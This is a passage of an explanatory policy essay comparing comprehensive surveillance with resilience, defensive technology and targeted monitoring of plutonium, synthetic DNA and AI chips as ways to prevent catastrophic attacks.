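Hanson also cites the legal saying that bad cases make bad law, meaning that a rule designed around one extreme case may work badly in ordinary ones. He suspects that existing institutions handle extreme scenarios especially poorly, and points to policymakers' bad response to extreme predictions about nanotechnology. If he is right, the authorities running a surveillance system might spend their effort on the wrong threat. Strict limits on abuse would not prevent this failure, which is distinct from tyranny.

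Hanson doubts that small groups are becoming more dangerous, which is a separate empirical question. He also says it may be very hard to weigh unlikely, extreme scenarios that favour more governance against those that favour less. This difficulty affects some of Bostrom's opponents too, because a world dictatorship lasting a thousand years is an extreme scenario that favours less governance. Hanson's priority is to improve governance so that people can get its benefits with fewer of its drawbacks.

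### Thiel's warning about world government

The investor Peter Thiel has used Bostrom's paper in a public warning about a world state. In a Hoover Institution interview recorded in October 2024, he discussed two stories from the early twentieth century in which the Antichrist comes to rule the world, though neither author explains convincingly how. Thiel thinks the answer became clear after 1945, when people first had reason to fear weapons that could end civilisation. Someone could win absolute power by talking constantly about Armageddon and promising peace and safety.

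The interviewer, Peter Robinson, read out Bostrom's remark that solving international coordination problems requires effective global governance. Thiel replied that "the Bostrom argument" also calls for extremely effective global policing. He said the authorities would have to monitor every keystroke everywhere to stop anyone from programming a dangerous AI. He compared a world state to an East Germany from which nobody could escape, with no outside power to check it.

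Thiel's account of Bostrom is partly wrong. He attributes to Bostrom the idea of forcing people to hold less diverse views. Bostrom does list diverse motives as a feature of the present world order, but he doubts that changing them would solve the problem, and he names the imposition of a single ideology as a danger of surveillance. Thiel also treats Bostrom's argument as a settled recommendation, though Bostrom presents it as one reason among others.

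Thiel describes how fear might lead a free society to accept total surveillance. Frightened people may agree to it whether or not the danger is real, so public support after an attack would be poor evidence that the surveillance was justified. But the danger may be real even if fear of it is politically useful. Thiel says people should worry about both Armageddon and world government, and much more about world government because nobody else does. That neglect is a reason to study the danger of world government, but it does not make the danger more likely. He also does not want to give up dangerous technologies, because he expects a society without growth to turn nasty and authoritarian.

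Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, describes how Thiel has since developed the theme in lectures and in two essays with Sam Wolfe. He portrays climate activists and AI safety researchers as unknowingly helping to build the institutions a future tyrant would need. Lichtenberg points out that Thiel's villain closely resembles the people who want to regulate his investments, which include Palantir, the surveillance and data-analysis company he co-founded. The resemblance is a good reason to examine the argument carefully, but it does not refute it. Lichtenberg's more serious objection is that the theory ends debate. If every regulator serves the Antichrist, there is no point in asking whether a particular rule is well designed, and requiring companies to screen DNA orders looks much like requiring everyone to wear a camera.

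### Amodei's two fears

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, fears both lone attackers and surveillance states. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he writes that few people have had both the ability and the wish to cause mass death. Releasing a plague has required something like a doctorate in molecular biology, and people with that training usually have a lot to lose. He worries that AI could guide a disturbed person of average ability through the work over weeks or months. In the model's terms, E would grow fastest among people whose P is already high.

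He takes seriously the objection that most such people may lack the patience, even with help, and that biological weapons may not appeal to them. He would bet against an immediate attack once one becomes widely possible. But across millions of people and a few years, he sees a serious risk of a major attack that could kill millions or more.

None of the remedies he proposes involves watching everyone. He wants AI companies to train their models to refuse dangerous requests and to run filters that block answers about biological weapons. These filters account for close to 5 per cent of the cost of running some of Anthropic's models. He also supports mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders, better vaccines and air purification. However, he has limited hopes for defence, because a disease spreads by itself while a response has to be organised.

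Amodei thinks people should probably worry substantially more about governments and other powerful actors using AI to seize or keep power. Today's autocrats depend on people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse, whereas AI might not. A powerful AI system might also read all the world's electronic communications and list everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who have never said so openly. He doubts a balance of power between countries would solve this, because each government could still use AI to repress its own people. The outside rivals Caplan describes might then offer less protection than they did in the twentieth century.

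He does not trust democracies to be immune either. He thinks the American government could probably record every conversation in public places without violating the constitution. Nobody could have sorted through so many recordings before, but AI could use them to work out the attitudes and loyalties of most citizens. He calls domestic mass surveillance a bright red line and "entirely illegitimate", and would support new legislation or even a constitutional amendment to prevent such abuses. But he also wants democracies to use AI for defence and intelligence, so his position depends largely on whether they can keep those tools from being used against their own citizens.

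He warns that an overreaction to AI-driven terrorism could lead to an autocratic surveillance state. His two positions are compatible as long as filters, screening and defence keep the risk of attacks low enough. He acknowledges that stronger evidence of danger might justify much stronger action. But he would have to choose between accepting the attacks and crossing his own red line if these narrower measures failed and Bostrom were right that only comprehensive surveillance could then prevent attacks.

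### Comparing the two risks

Bostrom's claim that some added risk of tyranny may be worth accepting is easier to judge with numbers. Suppose a surveillance system cuts the yearly risk of catastrophe by nine tenths but adds a 0.5 per cent yearly risk of lasting tyranny, and suppose that the tyranny would be half as bad as the catastrophe. If the yearly risk of catastrophe without the system is r, and the badness of a catastrophe counts as 1, then

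expected yearly loss without the system = r

expected yearly loss with the system = 0.1 × r + 0.5 × 0.5% = 0.1 × r + 0.25%

| Yearly risk of catastrophe at the start | Expected loss without the system | Expected loss with the system | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 0.35% | build it |
| about 0.28% | about 0.28% | about 0.28% | no difference |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.26% | do without it |

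The system reduces the expected loss by almost two thirds if the starting risk is 1 per cent a year, but more than doubles it if the starting risk is 0.1 per cent. Two people who agree about how dangerous surveillance is could therefore disagree about whether to build the system if they estimate the starting risk differently.

The result also depends on how bad the tyranny would be. It might be twice as bad as the catastrophe if, for example, it lasted for centuries while survivors of a catastrophe could recover. The system would then raise the expected loss from 1 per cent to 1.1 per cent, even at a starting risk of 1 per cent.

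All these inputs are invented for illustration. Caplan's estimate for a world with a single country, 25 per cent over a thousand years, is about 0.03 per cent a year if the risk is constant. If that figure replaces 0.5 per cent and tyranny is still half as bad as catastrophe, the system would do more good than harm at any starting risk above about 0.016 per cent. The two figures do not measure the same thing, because Caplan's estimate covers only regimes that last a thousand years or more, and a world government need not watch everyone. Still, an opponent of surveillance who relies on his numbers has to argue mainly from how terrible such a regime would be, because the yearly probability is small.

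The comparison leaves out the alternatives. If narrower measures had already reduced the risk from 1 per cent to 0.2 per cent a year, the system could remove only another 0.18 points, which is less than the 0.25 points counted against it. The comparison also assumes that tyranny is a risk only if somebody builds the system, though Bostrom's argument about panic suggests otherwise. If a society without the system faced a 0.3 per cent yearly risk of tyranny anyway, and the careful system replaced that risk with one of 0.5 per cent, it would add only 0.2 points, and the starting risk of catastrophe above which the system is worth building would fall to about 0.11 per cent. If Ćirković is right, however, the system would cut the risk of catastrophe by less than nine tenths.

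This also leaves out money, any reduction in ordinary crime, and the everyday effects of being watched on people who never live under a tyrant.

The comparison also depends on how long the system lasts. A 0.5 per cent yearly risk of tyranny adds up to about a 39 per cent chance over a century. If the danger of catastrophe is 1 per cent a year for twenty years and then disappears because somebody develops a good defence, the yearly figures add up to a prevented loss of 18 points. The system also causes a loss of 0.25 points for every year it exists, so it does more good than harm only if people dismantle it within about 72 years of building it. Sanchez argued that such systems are hard to dismantle.

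## The view that defence and resilience can replace surveillance

A society can survive attackers it never identifies if their attacks do little damage. In the four-factor model, this means lowering s instead of raising q. The target is just as demanding. To reach the 1,000-year median with ten million capable people and no interception, defences would have to defeat about 99.93 per cent of attempts. But an air filter works against a virus without anyone having to find the person who released it.

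### Buterin's defensive acceleration

The best-known programme of this kind is d/acc, short for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". Vitalik Buterin, who created the Ethereum blockchain, proposed it in a 2023 essay. His *d/acc* (2025) describes it as building technologies that favour defence without giving central authorities more power. "Differential" has the same sense as in Bostrom's differential technological development, and Buterin added the demand for decentralisation.

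He divides defence into physical, biological, cyber and information defence. His examples include solar panels and batteries that keep working when the grid fails, cleaner indoor air, vaccines with openly published designs, and software that is much harder to break into. For information defence, he likes Community Notes, which lets social network users attach corrections to misleading posts, and prediction markets, where people bet on future events and the prices serve as forecasts.

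Buterin wants these defences decentralised because he thinks central authorities are often the source of the risk. He notes that government-funded research may have started the Covid-19 pandemic, and that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the disease spreads through the air. He also expects that where attack is easy, people will live either in constant danger or under a ruler who takes power as everyone's protector and never gives it up. He mentions Bostrom's "freedom tag" as an extreme example of central control. In an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, he said that concentrating all power in one organisation to prevent an AI disaster would create a Big Brother that nobody could escape.

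The Covid examples show that central authorities make serious mistakes. They are weaker evidence that decentralised groups would have done better, since the American government's Operation Warp Speed did a great deal to get vaccines made and distributed quickly. Buterin concedes that projects that avoid central control often have no obvious way to make money, so he spends much of the essay on new ways to fund them.

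His larger concession concerns superintelligent AI. The criticism of his 2023 essay that he found most compelling was that building defences takes decades, while such AI might be only a few years away. Speeding up good technologies would then not be enough unless somebody also slowed down the bad ones, and he admits he had offered no specific way to do that. His preferred remedy is legal liability for AI users and the companies that develop or provide AI. He would also consider liability for the owners of any equipment that an AI hijacks, which would give them a strong reason to secure it.

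If liability were not enough, Buterin would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies all signed an approval each week. The same approval would cover every chip, so no government could exempt its own army. He leaves out consumer hardware because he does not want spy chips in laptops. He calls both liability and the chip controls stopgaps, since he expects that whatever a supercomputer can do, a laptop will probably do five years later. He would therefore accept shared central control over a limited class of machines for a few years. He hopes defences against hacking, disease and manipulation would be ready by then, since a hostile AI would probably have to use one of these.

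### Resilience or nonproliferation

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a similar position without expecting superintelligence. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they contrast resilience with nonproliferation, which means limiting how many people can obtain powerful AI. They borrow a definition of resilience as "the capacity of a system to deal with harm". In practice, this means acting before an attack or accident to reduce the damage.

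Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody can keep AI scarce for long, because the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and the cost of building them keeps falling. A government might start by inspecting a few data centres, but as training gets cheaper it would have more places to inspect, and effective restrictions would need "increasingly draconian measures". They add that relying on a few tightly held models is brittle, because a single leak could defeat the policy.

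In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan describe what enforcing restrictions on AI would take. Governments would have to restrict open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and even access to capable models over the internet. They would need a licensing system with continuing authority over which models companies may release, and might soon control which research people may publish. Nuclear nonproliferation was also very burdensome, but it was at least partly enforceable because bombs need enriched uranium, and AI has no comparable ingredient. Kapoor and Narayanan challenge advocates of restrictions to say where they would stop, and whether they would also limit the movement of researchers between countries.

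If this is right, a policy of keeping dangerous AI out of the wrong hands would require surveillance of a large part of the population, for the same reason that Bostrom's ban on glass and batteries would. That does not show that resilience would be enough, since both policies could fail.

The best evidence for resilience comes from computing. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that the internet allowed worms to spread by themselves and cause billions of dollars in damage. People dealt with them through better browsers and operating systems, automated testing, faster repairs and rewards for reporting flaws, without restricting who could own a computer. Attackers and defenders both had free tools that found flaws on a scale no human could match, and defenders came to use them routinely. The American government tried to restrict encryption software, which later became the basis of online banking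 and shopping. But Kapoor and Narayanan also note that a wave of terrorism after the invention of dynamite helped to expand surveillance by the FBI.

Kapoor and Narayanan concede that attackers on the early internet had a huge advantage for a brief period, when fifteen-year-olds could take down major shopping sites and search engines. A society can learn from a series of expensive computer worms, but it might not get a second chance after a pathogen that kills billions.

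They blame weak government for the lack of investment in resilience. Resilience requires action from legislators, agencies, hospitals and local authorities, whereas a president can restrict an AI company with one order. *Preparing for Launch*, from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, finds a similar gap in research. It criticises AI safety researchers for paying too little attention to solutions that would still work once dangerous capabilities had spread.

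Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), called resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and said it must become central. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and capable models to stay widely available, so their case does not depend on progress slowing down. But they also expect people and organisations to change slowly, which complicates their remedy because those same people and organisations have to build the defences. Kapoor and Narayanan had written earlier that year that an attacker does not have to wait for an organisation to adopt anything.

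*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) takes a more cautious position, recommending adaptation as a complement to measures that limit what AI systems can do.

### When more effort favours defence

The offence-defence balance is the relative ease of attacking and defending. One way to measure it is to divide what the defender spends by the least an attacker must spend to have a given chance of success. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, show that this ratio can change when both sides increase what they are already doing, although people often talk as if it were fixed for each technology.

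For example, a wall that covers half of a border is of little use because attackers can walk around it, so a complete wall is worth far more than twice as much. Attackers benefit from such gaps when investment in defence is low, but they lose this advantage as defenders invest enough to fill them.

Their model of software makes this precise. A program contains N unknown flaws. The attacker's effort is enough to find A of them and the defender's is enough to find D, each at random, with neither number larger than N. A flaw is useful to the attacker only if the defender has not found it, so

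expected number of usable flaws = A × (1 − D/N)

If there are ten flaws and both sides make equal effort, the attacker's advantage grows until each side can find five flaws, then shrinks to zero. The model assumes that a flaw is harmless once the defender finds it. The last column of the table shows the results if defenders repair only half of the flaws they find.

| Flaws each side finds, out of 10 | Usable flaws if defenders repair all they find | Usable flaws if they repair half |
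|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 2.55 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 3.75 |
| 7 | 2.1 | 4.55 |
| 10 | 0 | 5 |

If repair is slow, the advantage never shifts to the defender. Better tools for finding flaws keep helping the attacker until both sides have found all ten, with five still open. AI could therefore make software safer or more dangerous, depending on how fast people fix flaws.

Garfinkel and Dafoe also assume that nobody adds new flaws in the meantime and that the flaws attackers find are unrelated to the ones defenders find. If both sides instead use similar AI tools, they will tend to find the same flaws, leaving attackers fewer to exploit. Garfinkel and Dafoe think defence would clearly win in the long run if defenders could find most flaws faster than programmers create new ones.

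The result depends on there being a finite number of openings that the defender can cover. Covering them with vaccines for individual pathogens is difficult, because an attacker can choose or make a different pathogen. There are far fewer ways for a respiratory disease to spread between people than there are possible pathogens, and clean air protects against many pathogens at once. This is a reason to prefer defences that work without knowing what the attacker will use.

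Formal theory also gives some support to Buterin's view that free societies do best where defence is easy. In the two-state model of *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, states do best when defence has a strong advantage and worst when attack has a moderate one, because they then pay for large arsenals and still fight large wars. But the arsenals in this model deter attacks, which they would not do against the people in Bostrom's apocalyptic residual.

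### The adaptation buffer

Defenders need time to prepare for a dangerous AI capability. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls the time they have an "adaptation buffer". It starts when people can see that AI will soon have the capability, and ends when the capability is widely available.

The buffer exists because each new leading model costs more to train than the last, while the cost of matching any given level of performance falls quickly. A policy aimed at the most advanced models can therefore concentrate on a few huge computing clusters. Terrorism is a different problem because a model that can help a novice make smallpox stays dangerous after better models have overtaken it. Toner compares the falling cost to a world where a nuclear weapon needed less uranium every year. Inspectors would begin with enrichment plants and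 end up investigating anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

She would accept modest restrictions that lengthen the buffer, such as a delay before companies release the most capable models openly. Better forecasts would also lengthen it by letting defenders start earlier. Defenders should use the time to improve the security of power grids, stockpile protective equipment, screen orders for dangerous materials and prepare vaccine production. When she wrote, she thought the buffer had already begun for AI that helps novices make known pathogens.

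Defenders may have little time to prepare. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in 2026 that the best open-weight model was four to seven months behind the leading closed models on cyber tasks. The gap had previously been six to ten months. A hospital can install software updates in that time, but it would struggle to replace its ventilation. Toner says she does not like society's chances if AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive together within a few years. A surprise would leave defenders no time to prepare, as in Bostrom's example of a blogger publishing a simple recipe for mass destruction.

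Defenders also have to use the extra time they get. *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) compares wasting it to China's experience with Covid-19. Strict controls kept the virus out for about two years, but too few elderly people got vaccinated, and the available vaccines were weaker than the Western mRNA ones. When the government lifted the controls, a devastating wave of deaths followed.

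### Defending against pandemics

Buterin imagines an outbreak in 2042 to show what good biological defence might look like. Wastewater monitoring has already stopped two outbreaks early. This time the virus gets through, but a day after scientists sequence it, people can update their pocket air testers to recognise it. Most buildings already filter their air. Sixty per cent of people put on a mask when a tester beeps and stay at home if they are infected, and the outbreak dies out within two months. Instructions for making a vaccine arrive within weeks.

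The story is fiction, but its arithmetic is sound. An outbreak shrinks if each infected person infects fewer than one other on average. Suppose each person with a new virus infects three others on average at first, and 70 per cent of infections happen through shared indoor air. Cleaning the air five times as fast cuts the amount of virus in a well-mixed room by about 80 per cent. If infections through the air fall by the same share, the average drops from 3 to about 1.3. If 60 per cent of people then halve the number they infect by using masks and staying at home, the average drops to about 0.9 and the outbreak dies out.

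Defence of this kind does not have to be perfect. Surveillance might need to catch 99.93 per cent of attackers, whereas the measures in this example end the outbreak by stopping about 69 per cent of infections. However, an attacker may choose a pathogen that spreads more easily. If each infected person would otherwise infect six others on average, the same measures would reduce that to about 1.8, and the disease would keep spreading, though more slowly. Clean air would also do little against a disease that spreads by touch or through food.

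Slower spread is still valuable because it gives people time to make vaccines. If infections double every three days, one case could in theory grow to more than eight billion in 100 days, so even a vaccine ready by then would come too late. If other measures stretched the doubling time to fifteen days, there would be about 100 infections by that date. If an attacker infected a thousand people at once, there would be about 100,000, which is still manageable. Manufacturers produced the first Covid-19 vaccines within a year, which was fast by earlier standards but far slower than this example requires. Protective equipment and clean air would have to provide most of the protection in the first months.

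Early detection involves some surveillance, but it can detect diseases without monitoring individuals. A sewage sample may show that a virus is circulating in a district without showing who has it. In Buterin's story, thousands of people share readings from their air testers. Cryptographic proofs show that the readings are genuine without revealing who sent them, and added statistical noise hides what any one person contributed.

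The cost of air cleaning can be compared with Bostrom's estimate for comprehensive surveillance, $140 per person per year. For a class of thirty pupils, that comes to $4,200 a year, enough to buy several portable air cleaners. Equipping every workplace, home and train would be a much larger project, and electricity and replacement filters would add to the cost. But filters also reduce ordinary colds and flu and, unlike surveillance, would be of little use to a tyrant. Private funding for these defences has begun, and the OpenAI Foundation's *Resilience in the age of AI* includes protective equipment, indoor air cleaning and medical countermeasures among its priorities.

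Some of the measures that supporters of resilience recommend involve targeted monitoring, which means watching only a few people. Toner, like Kapoor and Narayanan, wants companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA. Screening reduces the number of people able to attack but does not protect those who are attacked.

### Repairing software before somebody attacks it

Software is the domain where AI has already changed both attack and defence. In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gave a small group of organisations access to Mythos, then its most capable model for cyber work, so they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had similar tools.

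Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* (2026) reports that Mythos and other new models found more flaws, and found them faster, but repairs did not speed up to match. Ee and Kraprayoon explain that repairs are slow because developers have to test each one, since a faulty repair can cause its own disaster. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted airports around the world. Administrators then have to test each repair again on their own systems and find a time to install it. This is the situation in the last column of the table.

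Publishing a software repair also starts a race between users installing it and attackers exploiting the flaw. Suppose researchers use AI to find a critical flaw in a programming language that most of the world's websites depend on, and its developers release a repair. Attackers can compare the old version with the new one to work out what the flaw was, then break into any site whose owner has not yet installed the repair.

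Defenders could win such a race without monitoring the world's programmers, but only if the right people found the flaw first and site owners acted quickly. Some owners might shut visitors out until they had installed the repair, but a water company or a hospital cannot close so easily.

Formal verification could reduce the number of such races. It uses mathematical proof to show that a program has a certain property for every input the proof covers, whereas ordinary testing tries only some inputs. Proving that the core of one small operating system, seL4, was correct took about 20 person-years, but Buterin lists formal verification among several technologies that are improving enough to make much better cybersecurity possible.

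In Garfinkel and Dafoe's terms, a proof closes every gap of one kind at once, leaving none for an attacker with a better model to find. But the proof covers only the property somebody chose to prove. For example, a proof that a program cannot crash with a memory error would not stop an attacker who had stolen an administrator's password.

The organisations that most need these tools may be the least able to use them. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) predicts a sharp increase in attacks and focuses on organisations with weaker security than their peers. Ee and Kraprayoon observe that many hospitals, utilities and ports got by with poor security because skilled attackers were scarce. AI makes attacks cheaper, but a hospital still needs staff who can supervise a new tool without interrupting care. An American government programme is spending more than $40 million on automated repair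 tools for hospitals. Ee and Kraprayoon want similar efforts for water, power and transport, with engineers sent to help organisations that cannot install the tools alone.

### Whether defence has to work everywhere

Clean air and verified software would not help against a weapon nobody has thought of yet. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, argue that defensive acceleration can succeed only if defences work in all relevant domains, which they call "a very strong requirement". They write for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt to the development of the most advanced AI. They expect dangerous capabilities to reach terrorists eventually if governments regulate AI only lightly. The threat of retaliation does not deter suicide attackers, so defenders would need to stop each kind of weapon directly. Biological weapons seem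 to them much easier to make than to defend against.

In the four-factor model, moderate protection against every kind of weapon can extend survival more than excellent protection against one kind. Suppose a million capable people make one attempt between them every ten years, half of the attempts use pathogens and half use some other weapon, and every undefended attempt succeeds. The median survival time is then about 7 years. A defence that defeats 99 per cent of the pathogen attempts raises it only to about 14 years, because the other weapon still works. If attackers notice and all switch to that weapon, the median falls back to about 7 years. Defences that defeat 90 per cent of attempts of each kind would raise it to about 69 years.

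One reply is that defence can succeed without stopping the attack. If masks, clean air and vaccines reduced the toll of a pathogen from 20 per cent of humanity to 2 per cent, it would fall far short of Bostrom's threshold for devastation, though more than 160 million deaths would still be the worst disaster in modern history. Stockpiles and good emergency planning also help against many kinds of attack, including some that nobody predicted, but they would not help much against a weapon that kills everyone quickly.

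Defence also doesn't have to work in every domain. If only two or three technologies greatly favour attackers, a society could restrict access to those and rely on defence for the rest. It would need to surveil everyone only if one of those technologies used ingredients as ordinary as glass and batteries. Bostrom wants a more general protection because nobody knows how many such technologies there are. However, comprehensive surveillance would have gaps too.

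Barnett and Scher accept that defensive acceleration may avoid some risks in practice. They also suggest surveillance as a complement, and think that using AI systems as the monitors and wiping their memories afterwards could probably protect privacy. The halt they prefer would rely largely on controlling specialised chips, so it would involve watching data centres more than private citizens. But one breakthrough that made powerful AI cheap to train could undo it, a weakness that Kapoor and Narayanan find in every form of nonproliferation. They expect such a breakthrough to do much more damage if governments have relied on restrictions and neglected defence.

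## The view that monitoring a few materials and services is enough

Controlling AI chips is one example of a wider approach. Its supporters would identify the few things an attacker cannot do without, monitor those closely, and leave everyone else alone. In the four-factor model, this lowers the number of capable people (E) and also raises the share of attempts intercepted (q) if sellers report suspicious buyers.

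### The plutonium economy

Nuclear reactors make plutonium as a by-product. In the mid-1970s American operators left it mixed with other reactor waste, which is so radioactive that a thief would need massive lead containers to carry it. The industry wanted to separate the plutonium and recycle it as fuel. Separated plutonium is much easier to carry, and the industry would have moved it between storage sites, fuel factories and reactors, where thieves could have tried to steal it at every stage.

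Russell Ayres (1975), in *Policing Plutonium*, predicted how guarding plutonium would affect civil liberties. Regulators accepted an error of up to 0.5 per cent in a plant's plutonium accounts. At a plant that handled ten tonnes a year, that would be 50 kilograms, enough for several bombs, and a careful employee might take it bit by bit without anyone noticing. Operators would therefore have to watch their staff as well as the plutonium. Congress had just authorised investigations of plutonium workers' "character, associations, and loyalty". At one fuel plant in Oklahoma, workers had to take lie detector tests in which they were asked whether they belonged to the union, had ever talked to reporters or had taken part in anti-nuclear activities.

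Ayres expected the government to watch outsiders too, with informers in radical groups and wiretaps on suspects. He doubted that judges would resist, since they had refused none of 816 applications for wiretap warrants in 1971 and only five of 860 in 1972. If somebody stole plutonium, he thought the case for "literally turning the country upside down" would be overwhelming. Detectors could not find well-wrapped plutonium at a distance, so police would have to search whole districts building by building, perhaps under martial law. He also feared long-term pressure for "a powerful central authority".

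Ayres advised weighing these harms before licensing any recycling, because courts would accept them once the danger was real. The political theorist Langdon Winner later used Ayres's work to argue that choosing a technology can mean choosing a form of authority. Winner granted that no machine strictly requires a particular politics, but thought the arguments for tighter control would become very hard to resist once the recycling plants were running.

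The United States never built the plutonium economy. By the time the law professor John Barton (1981) wrote *The Civil Liberties Implications of a Nuclear Emergency*, high interest rates, regulatory delays and slower growth in energy demand had held back nuclear power. Many of the new controls took effect anyway. Operators had to install barriers and detection devices, provide armed guards and report incidents to a network that included the FBI. There were rules on vetting staff, and federal teams were ready to search for hidden weapons. Barton no longer saw recycling plutonium as the main issue for civil liberties, and worried more about terrorists who got weapons-grade material from a military programme or from abroad.

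France is a better test of Ayres's prediction because it has used recycled plutonium in commercial reactors since 1987. It moves the material across the country under armed guard, but it has not had to search whole cities for stolen plutonium, and it remains a democracy. Still, a few state-controlled companies handle French plutonium in considerable secrecy, which fits Winner's view that such a material favours central authority, at least in its immediate surroundings.

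All this weakens the claim that a society has to watch everyone as soon as it has a catastrophic material. It is much less informative about a society where the material is already in private hands. Ayres's most alarming predictions were about what would follow a theft, and there is no publicly known theft of enough plutonium for a bomb from a civilian plant. His argument also supports targeted monitoring in one respect, because he wanted to keep plutonium out of commerce so that it would give nobody a reason to tap phones.

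In May 2025 President Trump ordered an end to most of a programme that diluted and buried surplus US plutonium. The Department of Energy (2026) is now negotiating with five companies that could turn nearly 20 tonnes of it into reactor fuel or use it in research. International inspectors treat eight kilograms as enough for one bomb, so 20 tonnes would be enough for about 2,500. The department promises legally binding safeguards, continuous monitoring and independent oversight. *Trump plan to give start-ups plutonium harvested from Cold War–era nuclear weapons* (Kovac, 2026) cites experts who consider the plan risky. The United States also has no reactors of the type that burns mixed plutonium and uranium fuel.

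### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Biologists can order custom DNA online. In 2002 scientists showed that they could make poliovirus from chemically synthesised material. Private groups then developed software to screen orders, and DNA suppliers used it voluntarily, according to Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026) in *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*. In April 2024 the American government required federally funded life scientists to buy from companies that screen orders. A year later the president ordered agencies to revise or replace those rules, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*.

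The White House issued the replacement on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit organisation, sets out the procedure:

1. Anyone with federal life-sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA from a certified supplier, which has to verify its customers.
2. The supplier puts every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code) through screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. The software looks for sequences linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins.
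3. The operator of the software reports flagged orders to federal authorities such as the FBI, and the supplier reports any concern that it cannot resolve.
4. The supplier keeps its records for at least eight years.

The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA inside a customer's own laboratory. A new machine must not run a job unless a verified screener has authorised it, apart from limited offline use under conditions that NIST has checked. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding at once and be ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole institution. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

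Its largest gap is that it does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. A supplier with both kinds of customer may decide to screen everyone, but one with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports other gaps that biosecurity experts found. Kevin Esvelt of MIT says somebody could split a dangerous sequence into short pieces and order them from different suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University notes that the rules do not cover the many benchtop machines already in laboratories, and that people can modify organisms without synthesising DNA from scratch. Both still think screening is worth having, though Gronvall calls it one tool among many and wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness.

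Congress could close the main gap. Bills in both chambers would make screening compulsory more widely, and NTI wants legislators to merge them into one law that covers every supplier, reseller and manufacturer of benchtop machines. Several leaders of companies that make synthetic DNA signed an open letter in favour of legal requirements in June 2026, as did the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The European Commission has included screening in a proposed biotechnology law, according to the campaign group ARI (2026).

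The biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio wants more than 80 per cent of providers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90 per cent to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). Suppose that 80 per cent of providers screen and nine in ten of those catch a particular dangerous order. If an attacker picks a provider at random, there is a 72 per cent chance that the order is caught. If the only penalty is a refusal, the attacker can try elsewhere, and has about an 81 per cent chance of finding a provider that fills the order within five attempts. If the first refusal brings a visit from the police, the chance of success stays close to 28 per cent. A rule on reporting refused orders may therefore matter as much as the screening software.

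The calculation assumes that attackers don't know which companies are careless. If they did, they would go straight to one of those, and the 72 per cent would fall to zero. Monrad and colleagues therefore also want "strategic ambiguity", in which companies and governments disclose too little for a bad actor to tell who might let an order through. This would make it harder for the public to check whether the system works.

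### Tracking chips and verifying a halt

Developers train the most capable AI models on many thousands of specialised chips that run together for weeks or months. Only a few companies can make such chips, and the data centres that house them use as much electricity as a town, so they are much easier to find than a person with a laptop. Monitoring the chips and data centres could limit who can build an AI system that helps attackers, though it would not catch anyone planning an attack.

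To monitor chips, a regulator would first record each one and its buyer at the factory. Owners of large clusters would report where their chips are, and inspectors would visit to count them. Satellite images and electricity records could help find undeclared clusters.

Finding out what the chips are doing is harder, because a company can use the same ones to train a new model or to run an old one for its customers. Inspectors could limit the connections between groups of chips, so that each group could serve customers but the groups could not work together on a large training run. Alternatively, the chips could keep a record of their work in short segments. Inspectors would choose some segments at random, repeat the calculations on a secure machine and check whether the results match. If a developer falsified 5 per cent of the segments, a random check of 60 would find at least one false segment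 about 95 per cent of the time (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). Inspectors would not need to read anyone's conversations or take away a copy of the model, but they could only check chips they knew about.

Barnett and Scher would use this kind of monitoring to make a worldwide halt to dangerous AI work possible. They call the technical, legal and institutional means of stopping the work an "Off Switch", and the stop itself a "Halt". They think even people who see no need for a halt should want the ability to call one. A halt would last until researchers had good reason to think development could safely resume, which might take decades.

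Much of the design is still missing. Barnett and Scher list among their open questions how governments can monitor the computing power they know about, how much of it they would need to monitor during a halt, and what they could use besides chips. They rate the risk of misuse under a halt as low, but the risk that the world gets stuck with a bad regime as medium. They also ask how to protect "algorithmic secrets", the methods that make training more efficient. If those methods spread, inspectors would face the growing number of sites that Kapoor and Narayanan warn about. For example, if the number of chips needed for a given capability fell by two thirds every year, a model that took 100,000 chips today would take about 1,200 in four years.

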